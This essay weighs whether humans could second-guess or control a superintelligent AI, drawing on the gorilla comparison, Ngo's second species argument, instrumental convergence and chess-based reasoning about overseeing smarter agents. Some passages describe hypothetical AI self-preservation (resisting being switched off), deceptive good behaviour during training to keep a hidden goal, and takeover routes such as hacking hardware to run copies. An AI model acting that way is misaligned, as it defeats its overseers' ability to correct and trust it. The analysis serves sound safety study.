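# Humans as the Second Smartest Species: Could a Superintelligence Be Second-Guessed or Controlled?

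## The comparison and the terms it needs

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet they survive only where people leave them forest and keep poachers out. The usual explanation for this human power is intelligence. Some philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that a machine much more intelligent than any person could put humanity in the gorillas' position, so that what happened to people would depend mainly on what the machine did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named this worry the gorilla problem. He defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. *The Control Problem*, a web page by the futurist group Transpolitica, quotes his definition in full. The reasoning behind the worry is called the second species argument,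 which holds that humans rule other species through intelligence, so smarter machines could come to rule humans.

### From horses to gorillas

The comparison predates computers. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than plants or animals ever had, and that people were building their own successors. In time, he wrote, humans would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build the next generation. He recognised that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and in 1863 machinery was already making machinery. He closed with a call to destroy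 every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant, since his example of a vestigial organ in a machine is the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe.

In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if they kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. He compared the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. Nobody worries about pigs, he said, because people have lived with them for so long without their intelligence much increasing. But he thought that such machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk from about the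 same time, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he pointed to *Erewhon*, which grew out of Butler's letter. Scholars still disagree about how much Turing was joking.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, left animals out of the comparison and gave a reason to think that the gap between machine and human intelligence could grow very wide. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep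 it under control". Writers who quote the passage often drop that condition, as Gizmodo noted, along with Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already honest and willing, or if people can check what it tells them.

The Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the now familiar version of the comparison, in which the animal is the gorilla. The fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on the machine. Bostrom added that humans have an advantage, since "we get to make the first move". In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcribed on Amara), he said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound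 for pound, as a fit man, yet its fate still depends on people. He also answered the objection that people could simply switch a machine off. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off, he said, but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them.

Russell (2017) used the name "gorilla problem" in an April 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He imagined gorillas holding a meeting on whether it had been a good idea for their ancestors to give rise to something smarter, and concluding that it had been a terrible one. His October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, described species that "survive only because we deign to allow it". The economics writer Noah Smith made a similar comparison in February 2026, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026). He wrote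 that his pet rabbit had bitten his finger, and that if the rabbit had been a tiger he would now be dead. People keep pets that they can restrain, he observed, but from now on they will be "sleeping next to a tiger".

The choice of animal matters more than these writers acknowledge. Horses and dogs are useful, and people feed them. Gorillas are of little practical use to most people and survive only as long as people tolerate them. A tiger is dangerous to anyone near it. Each comparison implies a different prediction about how the machine would behave, and a difference in intelligence alone doesn't determine which animal is the right one.

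### Three questions that can have different answers

Whether people could second-guess a smarter machine, whether they could control it, and how it would treat them are separate questions, and in ordinary life their answers can differ. To second-guess the machine is to examine its choice and tell whether it is mistaken or against people's interest. The three questions seem to be one in the case of gorillas, because gorillas can neither second-guess nor control humans, and humans have treated them badly.

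A patient who cannot tell whether her surgeon's advice is right can still refuse the operation, so she has control but cannot second-guess the surgeon. A bus passenger who knows the town can second-guess a driver who misses a turning, but he has no control over the bus and can only shout. A dog on a vet's table can neither check the diagnosis nor leave, though it usually goes home healthier.

The answers affect one another. The patient's power to refuse does her little good if she cannot tell when to use it, and anyone who is sure of being treated well has less need to check or control the other party. The smarter party does not always have control, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gives the example of a baby controlling its mother.

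### Five definitions

A *superintelligence* is a system that is far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Even the strongest chess program does not qualify, because it is better than humans only at chess.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not make chimpanzees any safer from humans. Russell's reply seems right to me, but a weaker form of Kelly's point still holds.

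The relevant measure is the *capability gap*, which is how much better one party is than the other at the tasks that determine the outcome. A better memory for digits, for example, does not determine which species keeps the other in captivity.

*Control* is the ability to set, correct or stop what an agent does, even when the agent would choose otherwise. A machine that follows instructions because its goals happen to match those of its operators may therefore not be under their control.

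*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Transpolitica gives the example of money, which nearly all people want, even though their goals differ widely, because it helps with most of those goals. For a machine, the equivalents would include computing power and staying switched on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that no instinct is necessary, since a machine will fail at whatever objective it has if someone switches it off.

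The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell grants that the program might understand the trouble, but says its goal would give it no reason to avoid it. The thesis concerns only what is possible. It implies that high intelligence does not guarantee kindness in a machine, but it does not settle which goals people will build or train into one.

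### Putting a number on the gap

In chess the capability gap has a measure, the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If D is a player's own rating minus the opponent's, the formula is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For equal players, D is 0 and the power of ten is 1, so each player's expected score is a half. With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. With a gap of 800 points, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so it is 10 to 1 at 400 points, 100 to 1 at 800 and 1,000 to 1 at 1,200.

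An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who scores 91% over a hundred games may have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82 and drawn 18. The formula also never reaches 100%, so the weaker side always has some chance in a single game. How much that chance matters depends on how many contests there are and which side has to win them. If draws are impossible and an overseer with a 400-point advantage must win ten independent contests in a row, the chance of success is 0.909 to the tenth power, or about 39%. An overseer with a 400-point disadvantage would do far worse.

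Chess ratings measure one skill under fixed rules, in games where both sides start with the same pieces. There is no Elo rating for running a country or escaping from a data centre, and a large gap in chess skill need not mean a large gap in either of those abilities.

### When an analogy carries weight

An argument from analogy is strong when the two cases share the feature that produced the outcome, and no difference between them would prevent that outcome. Suppose two neighbouring houses are both painted red, and one burns down because of bad wiring. The neighbour has no reason to worry about the paint, but he should worry a good deal if his house has the same wiring, unless he has fitted a fuse that the burned house lacked.

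Russell uses much the same test to reject AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The Mars case is reassuring because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. The remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but never took over the world fails in the same way, because arithmetic was never what gave humans their position.

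The same test applies to the gorilla comparison, in which human intelligence is supposed to explain why gorillas depend on humans. But Transpolitica attributes humans' ability to hold their own against stronger animals to technology and strength of numbers as well as cunning. If technology and numbers mattered more than cunning, one clever program with neither would resemble early humans less than the comparison suggests. A million copies of it with access to factories would resemble them more closely. Gorillas also did not design, train or test humans before letting them loose, and that difference could prevent the same outcome.

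The writer Mike Brock pressed the objection in September 2026 in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, asking, "Which properties of the animal are we attributing to the software?" (Brock, 2026). He complained that the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture helplessness without establishing which capacities would give the software power over people who resist. This is a fair complaint about the comparison on its own. It shows that the argument needs further steps and evidence for them, not that its conclusion is false.

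Several kinds of evidence bear on those steps. Philosophical argument can show what follows from the premises, but not whether they are true. Mathematical proofs are certain, but they cover only the idealised machines and overseers they define. Nature and history offer real cases of unequal parties living together, though nobody can neatly compare the gaps between them with the gap between humans and a machine. In handicap games against chess and Go programs, researchers can measure both the gap and the head start that makes up for it, all within fixed rules. Experiments with a weaker judge and a stronger AI system test oversight directly, on systems that fall short of superintelligence. People who already supervise AI systems at work face real pressures of time, cost and habit, but they can still follow much of what they are checking.

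## The second species argument, premise by premise

Brock's complaint was that too many separate claims hide inside the word "smarter". Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, wrote those claims out one by one in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Ngo takes to mean AI that does about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. His version of the second species argument has four premises:

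1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, meaning that they will aim at outcomes people don't want and will compete with what people do want.
4. Building such AIs would lead to the AIs gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a "significant chance" of all this happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and next most confident that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control. He is less sure that their goals would be misaligned, and least sure that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals at all. He judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

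The conclusion needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66% (0.9⁴). At 70% each, it would be about 24%. These figures are only an illustration, since Ngo gives none, but someone can find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. A 24% chance of losing control of the future would still be alarming. Ngo borrows an example from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People should prepare even if they doubt the message and have no idea whether the aliens are hostile. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1%, because a probability that low would be a sign of some basic confusion in the argument.

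Shorter versions of the argument leave out some of the steps. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from 2024, begins with the claim that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. It concludes that if another "species" with better abilities arrived, humans would lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value. It also claims that AI will be that species. This version has no premise about what the AI wants, so its conclusion depends on unstated assumptions about agency and misaligned goals, which Ngo states as premises. AI Impacts quotes a remark by Sam Altman that supplies part of what is missing. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it.

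The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a two-sentence version of the argument in the opening essay of his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Carlsmith says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has to explain the risk briefly. His premise assumes that AGIs would be more powerful than humans, which Ngo leaves to his last premise. When he has more time, Carlsmith adds that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflict with human interests, which leaves open whether the goals will conflict. The essay is mostly a plea for people to meet new minds with more gentleness and wonder.

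### What the gorilla comparison supports

The gorilla comparison is mainly relevant to the premise about control, because it is a real case in which one species' greater abilities came with power over another's fate. It is little evidence on whether engineers will build machines far more intelligent than people, since it shows only that large differences in general ability are physically possible.

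The gorilla comparison gives no direct support to the two premises Ngo trusts least, those about agency and misaligned goals, because it concerns animals whose wants, such as land, food and safety, came from evolution. Ngo concedes that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. He also admits that his arguments about AI goals may lean too heavily on treating machines like people, though he sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

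Even if the argument is only about control, one pair of species is a small sample. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths and have not obviously dominated them. The example is evidence against a general rule that more intelligent animals control less intelligent ones. It is weaker evidence against the argument from human dominance, because elephants and moths seldom want the same thing and an elephant could do very little about moths if it tried. Humans gained their power through more than being somewhat smarter than other animals, and culture was part of it.

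### Intelligence as a single quantity

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, challenged an assumption behind the premise that people will build much more intelligent AIs. He argued that people wrongly picture intelligence as one substance, so that the cleverer of two beings knows everything the other knows and more. His "iron law" is that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Brains compensate by combining many specialised programs, which he calls idiot savants, for jobs such as judging spatial relations, reading emotional expressions and avoiding contagion. Adding more programs reduces their collective stupidity but never eliminates it. On this view, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover, and adding transistors will not produce one.

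Brock adds that even careful writers mean different things by "intelligence". The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, while Bostrom uses it to mean roughly the ability to find means to an end. A system can do very well on familiar tasks because of its training and still be slow to learn unfamiliar ones, so anyone who ranks humans against machines should explain what the ranking measures.

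In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, Ngo replied that nobody can yet define general intelligence precisely, but he thought that treating it as something one can have more or less of was a good first approximation. He cited a parody paper. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could be bigger than a human because size has several dimensions, such as height and weight. He also observed that the industrial revolution greatly increased people's ability to harness energy before anyone had a precise concept of energy.

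The parody is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it helps less in mixed cases, where one thing is taller and the other heavier. A stronger reply is that the worry requires only a capability gap, since Ngo states it in terms of "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". Tooby's theory also allows for such a gap. It treats humans, too, as bundles of idiot savants, and their abilities were still enough to put gorillas at their mercy.

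Speed alone could open such a gap. In the interview with Filan, Ngo imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, with their computers sped up to match. They would do 500 years of thinking in six months. The advantage is clear without a theory of general intelligence, although Ngo noted that they would find it much harder to engage with the outside world. Tooby and Brock give good reasons to state the premise in terms of particular abilities, but no good reason to think it is false.

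### The wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the premise that the machines would pursue goals that set them against people. He asks why superhumanly intelligent robots, even if they existed, would want to depose their masters. In a passage quoted by Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he wrote that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence finds new means to a goal, but the goal comes from somewhere else. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him attributing despots to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate, and arguing that nothing about intelligent systems makes the same result inevitable.

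LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI lacks a survival instinct because it did not evolve by natural selection. They pointed to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The desire to dominate seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. *The Selfish Machine* applies the point to the gorilla problem, noting that natural selection produced both humans and gorillas but does not produce AI.

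This is a convincing argument against the idea that intelligence creates ambition by itself, but the more careful defenders of the second species argument don't rely on it. Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom treats as a reason for concern. The two disagree about whether an agent with no wish to dominate would seek power anyway. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, the usual reply to his argument.

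Suppose a government gives an AI system the goal of cutting the country's electricity use as far as possible over the next fifty years. Even without pride or a fear of death, the system would do better if it had more computing power, had authority over the grid, and ran no risk of a new minister switching it off in the third year. Seeking power would therefore be good planning. Elephants don't make fifty-year plans, so they are poor evidence about whether such a system would seek power.

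Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to acquire resources only if its goals are large enough. A system that has to translate one letter gains almost nothing from owning a power station, and trying to get one would be slow and risky. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on the premise that AIs will pursue large-scale goals, which is the premise Ngo doubts most. Ngo's reasons for believing it are that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that a system may apply what it has learned to goals of larger scope.

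Tooby found it reassuring in 2015 that AIs had only trivial motives and could take only a narrow range of actions, such as running refineries. He wrote that turning them into motivated agents able to act "would be insane". Companies have since partly done this. Brock quotes Anthropic's description of its agents as language models that use tools in a loop and respond to the results. He rightly adds that a system can choose actions that lead to an outcome without feeling any concern for that outcome, and that resisting interruption would not prove that it feared death. The difference would hardly matter to the people trying to interrupt it. But a system that completes a programming task by using tools in a loop does not yet have a large-scale goal, and the objection from motive still largely holds until people build one that does.

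### Humans build the machines

Gorillas did not design or train humans, and Carlsmith concedes that the comparison with arriving aliens breaks down for the same reason, since "we get to build the aliens in question". LeCun and Zador go further in Scientific American and claim that intelligence in AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. If they are right, the premise of misaligned goals is false, however powerful the machine.

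Engineers have a real advantage in understanding AI systems. Ngo observes that they can read every connection strength in a neural network and change each one to see what happens, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Engineers can also reward a system for explaining its reasoning and compare it with earlier versions. If systems slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, people will have a clear warning about more intelligent ones.

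But building a system is different from choosing its goals. In a typical training run, nobody writes a goal into the network. A program gives the network a task, scores the output, adjusts the connection strengths to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and repeats this many times. The score depends on what the system does, so two systems can earn the same score for different reasons. A shop assistant who never steals may be honest, or may know that the manager is watching. For this reason, Ngo thinks people should treat the scoring rule as a tool for shaping a system's motives, not as a specification of the goal they want.

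One commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* described how this could go badly wrong. Suppose a system in training already has some arbitrary long-term goal. In many cases, that goal is most likely to be achieved if the system still has it after release, so the system has a reason to score well and avoid further changes. Its good behaviour would then look the same as that of a system with the intended goal. Ngo raises a similar problem for testing. If a system that works out that treachery is possible always works out at the same moment that it would not succeed yet, people may see no warning until they build a system that expects to succeed.

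These arguments show that training can produce the wrong goal and that tests can miss it, but they don't show how often this would happen. The commenter assumes that the system already has the wrong long-term goal. Ngo's claim that goals will be misaligned "by default" rests on his judgement that human desires are complicated and that the present tools for shaping AI goals are inadequate. A slightly wrong goal may also be harmless, as when a system overuses polite phrases. The premise requires a conflict serious enough to matter once the system has power, and the arguments from training show only that such a conflict is possible.

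### From capability to power

The best-known critics of the premise about loss of control are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform society. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a Substack essay, describes their diagram of two views of how greater AI capability might lead to loss of control. In the view they reject, more capable systems become more powerful almost automatically. They look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety. Even a program with the skill to run a bank cannot do so until somebody gives it access to the accounts, and the people who oppose it will have AI tools too.

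Ngo concedes much of this. He doubts that one modern human, dropped into the Stone Age with today's scientific knowledge, could take over the world. That person could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have no infrastructure. Ngo also expects people in power to act when they see their power declining.

Most of those limits don't apply to software. Training a system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies, and Ngo thinks "second species" describes that situation better than it describes a single machine. He describes two ways humans might then lose control. In scenarios from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one system makes technological breakthroughs that let it seize power.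 In a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AIs gain influence inside ordinary companies and institutions until people could no longer recover if the systems all failed together.

Christiano's scenario is the harder one for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer, because the institutions they rely on would be the ones handing over power. The profit motive and US-China rivalry, both mentioned in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, would push those institutions to do so.

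Ngo already counts AI tools on the human side. He compares all humans and aligned AIs as one group with all misaligned AIs as another, which is fairer than comparing one unaided person with one machine. Grouping them this way helps people only if the AIs on their side are aligned, which again raises the question of how well training sets goals. The comparison also assumes that people would be on the same side. One reader replied by asking where this "us" was coming from, and predicted that people would rush to enlist AIs against one another and remove safety constraints to gain an edge.

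In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu tries to calculate how much intelligence matters by itself. He treats impact on the world as a product of intelligence, knowledge and control, though he allows that knowledge and control can have effects without much intelligence. By "control" he means the set of actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and access.

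In his model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability β (beta), which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. The chance of a productive pick is therefore:

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Dividing this figure for a more intelligent agent by the figure for a less intelligent one shows how much faster the more intelligent agent finds something productive. If the agents have β of 0.9 and 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive, their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises towards 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

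In Luuk's model, intelligence does not shorten the tests themselves. In simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as they might be in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as physical experiments might. Slow authorisation for a tenth of the steps cut the advantage of the 0.9 agent over the 0.1 agent in the software setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that governments should put more effort into restricting what AI systems may do and know than into limiting how intelligent they are.

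The reasoning about slow tests is sound, but the ceiling of 9 comes from the choice of 0.1 for the weaker agent. With 0.009 the ceiling is 100, and the model doesn't establish where humans belong on that scale. The model also assumes that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test next. A better scientist may design a quicker test or learn more from each result, and a persuasive agent might get an official to sign the authorisation early. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital domains, and that a sufficiently intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. His results are mostly evidence against a sudden takeover through new physical inventions. They have little bearing on Christiano's slower scenario, because there people grant the access themselves.

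Ngo thinks running AGIs on secure hardware and allowing them only pre-approved actions would be significantly safer, but he expects competition to favour putting an AGI assistant on almost everyone's phone.

### Control comes in levels

The second species argument reaches a conclusion about control of humanity's whole future, but people can lose control of much less than that. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that many writers on the subject never define what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than being able to set, correct or stop what a machine does. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. They observe that writers often assume people who lose control of an AI system would also lose control of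 the things they care about, without explaining how.

On this definition, control depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. The airline lost control of some prices but not of the company, and humanity lost no control. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. Such losses do not require anything close to a superintelligence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss by how many people it affects, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt.

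Ngo's last premise concerns the far end of that range. A chatbot's unauthorised discounts are weak evidence for it, and the smaller losses of control would remain even if it were refuted. Gorillas still choose what to eat and where to sleep, but they have no say in whether the forest stays standing. People living alongside a superintelligence could likewise keep control of their daily lives but lose control of the decisions those lives depend on.

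Chin and colleagues also list the requirements for staying in control. One is a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. An off switch only provides a way to intervene, so the people holding it are in much the same position as the surgeon's patient, who can refuse treatment but can't tell when she should.

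## Can anyone predict an agent smarter than themselves?

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this question while writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with a direct link to a computer. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human with that kind of help. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) recalled that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

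Yudkowsky rephrased the moral as a rule, which appears in *Vinge's Law* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI. A character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think. Authors can cheat a little. A novelist can spend months on a puzzle the detective solves in seconds, or plant the crucial key three chapters early. These tricks make a character look quick but don't give her ideas the author could not have had.

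Vinge made a similar distinction for machines. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever have a human insight. Given enough time, people could retrace the steps of a mind that was only faster than theirs, but they might never be able to follow one that was better in this deeper way.

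### The argument from Deep Blue

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Suppose an amateur could always predict Deep Blue's moves. She could then play as well as Deep Blue by making whatever move it would make in her position. Since she doesn't play that well, she can't always predict its moves. The same is true of Deep Blue's engineers, who lost that ability when they made the program better at chess than they were.

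The argument doesn't rule out predicting some of a smarter agent's actions. An amateur can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as an obvious recapture. She could be right nine times out of ten and still lose every game, because the moves she misses decide the games.

The principle also covers only prediction without a machine's help. One reader of Arbital objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and arrive at its exact move. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue needed far more than a million steps for a move, and even a million steps at one per second would take more than eleven days without sleep. A second copy of the computer would give the answer quickly, but an overseer who relied on it would have to trust the copy.

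### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

The amateur still knows that Deep Blue will almost certainly beat her. Yudkowsky calls her state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, in which she is unsure what the smarter agent will do but fairly sure that it will achieve its goal. He compares it to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turns, but she is confident of reaching the airport.

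We can predict the result a system will reach without predicting each step, even when the system is as simple as a thermostat. Anyone who reads its setting can tell how warm the room will be next Tuesday, though nobody can say exactly when the heating will turn on. Such a forecast is possible when the forecaster knows what result the system works towards and has reason to think it can correct its course on the way.

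Yudkowsky imagines an amateur chess player who, at every turn, writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. Another computer, RandomBlue, picks each of its moves at random according to those probabilities. If she gives Deep Blue a 5% chance of retreating a bishop, RandomBlue has a 5% chance of doing so. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and easily beat RandomBlue.

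This is because the two players make unlikely moves for different reasons. Suppose that in every position she assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that look to her like blunders, and that her forecasts are well calibrated, so things she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Over forty moves, either opponent will make about two such moves on average, and RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). RandomBlue chooses them by lottery, so she has no reason to change her low opinion of them, and she wins a piece. Deep Blue makes such a move only if its search rated it above every alternative, including the one she expected. She should then conclude that the move is probably better than she thought, or that the obvious move was worse.

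Her forecasts seem to contradict each other. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If her forecasts for the two opponents match at every position, multiplying them out should give both the same chance of winning. In practice she cannot do the multiplication because there are far too many possible games, so she forecasts the result from Deep Blue's record and what she knows about how it chooses moves. Someone with unlimited computing power would notice the conflict and resolve it by giving a probability close to zero to any Deep Blue move that would really be a blunder.

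Her confidence also depends on the two sides starting from equal positions. People can beat chess programs whose moves they cannot foresee if they start with enough extra pieces.

### When the strange move was a mistake

In 1997 Kasparov briefly faced something like RandomBlue and mistook its play for Deep Blue's. Andrew Boyd of the University of Houston tells the story in his radio essay *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov won, the computer made a move that seemed crazy. He spent the evening analyzing it with his own chess computer and decided that Deep Blue had been trying to tempt him into a long, losing sequence, but a bug had caused the move.

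Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, has described the move as random, according to UALR Public Radio (2014). That may be too simple, because according to the book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in a post in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the program selected a move that would have prolonged the game, but the bug made it play one that lost at once. The move was not a sign of deep calculation on either account.

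The next day Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn. Campbell guesses that he missed the draw because he assumed that the machine could not have made a mistake. Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½, so a draw in that game would have tied the match if the other games had gone the same way. Boyd, however, thinks that nobody will ever fully understand how the strange move affected Kasparov's play. Campbell's explanation may also be incomplete, because Kasparov suspected that a human grandmaster had helped the machine in the second game.

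### How often an objection is right

Kasparov's reasoning would have been sound against a player that never makes mistakes. The more often a player makes mistakes, the more an observer should trust her own objections.

Suppose an observer flags 80% of a player's bad moves and mistakenly flags 10% of the good ones. If 30% of the player's moves are bad, then in 1,000 moves the observer flags 240 of the 300 bad ones and 70 of the 700 good ones. About 77% of the flagged moves (240 of 310) are therefore bad.

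Now suppose a stronger player errs only 1% of the time. Of 1,000 moves, 10 are bad and she flags 8 of them, but she also flags 99 of the 990 good moves. Only 8 of her 107 flags are right, or about 7.5%. Her eye for a bad move is as good as before, and she is now wrong more than nine times out of ten when she objects. If e is the player's error rate, the general formula is:

probability that a flagged move is bad = 0.8e / (0.8e + 0.1(1 − e))

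Half of her objections are correct when e, the player's error rate, is one in nine. Against any player that errs less often, most of her objections are mistaken. For half of them to be correct against the player that errs 1% of the time, she would have to cut her false alarms from 10% of good moves to about 0.8%.

The calculation overstates her ability in one respect, because it assumes that she spots the same share of mistakes however good the player is. Better players stop making obvious mistakes, so the mistakes they still make are usually harder to see. If she flagged only 20% of the stronger player's bad moves, 2% of the moves she flagged would be bad.

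An objection that is probably wrong can still be worth making. If 7.5% of her objections are right, she raises about twelve false alarms for each real mistake she catches. She should still object if blocking a good move wastes a day and letting a bad one through wastes a month. Doctors order follow-up tests for the same reason, even when most of the patients they test are healthy.

An agent at the far end of this scale is what Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls efficient. An agent is efficient relative to a person, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. The closest familiar example is the price of shares in large companies. Prices can be badly wrong, but someone who claims to know reliably which shares will rise by 10% next month is almost certainly mistaken. A chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player,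 who will never find a better move by studying the board. The article acknowledges that the program can still make real mistakes, and that a grandmaster with hours to think might find one.

If a superintelligence were efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, nobody could usefully second-guess its skill. But Christiano objected in a comment on the page that few arguments about superintelligence depend on a system being smarter than people in every way, and that the safety problem does not change in kind at that point. A machine could be capable enough to be dangerous and still make many mistakes that people can recognise, and human objections would be valuable in those areas.

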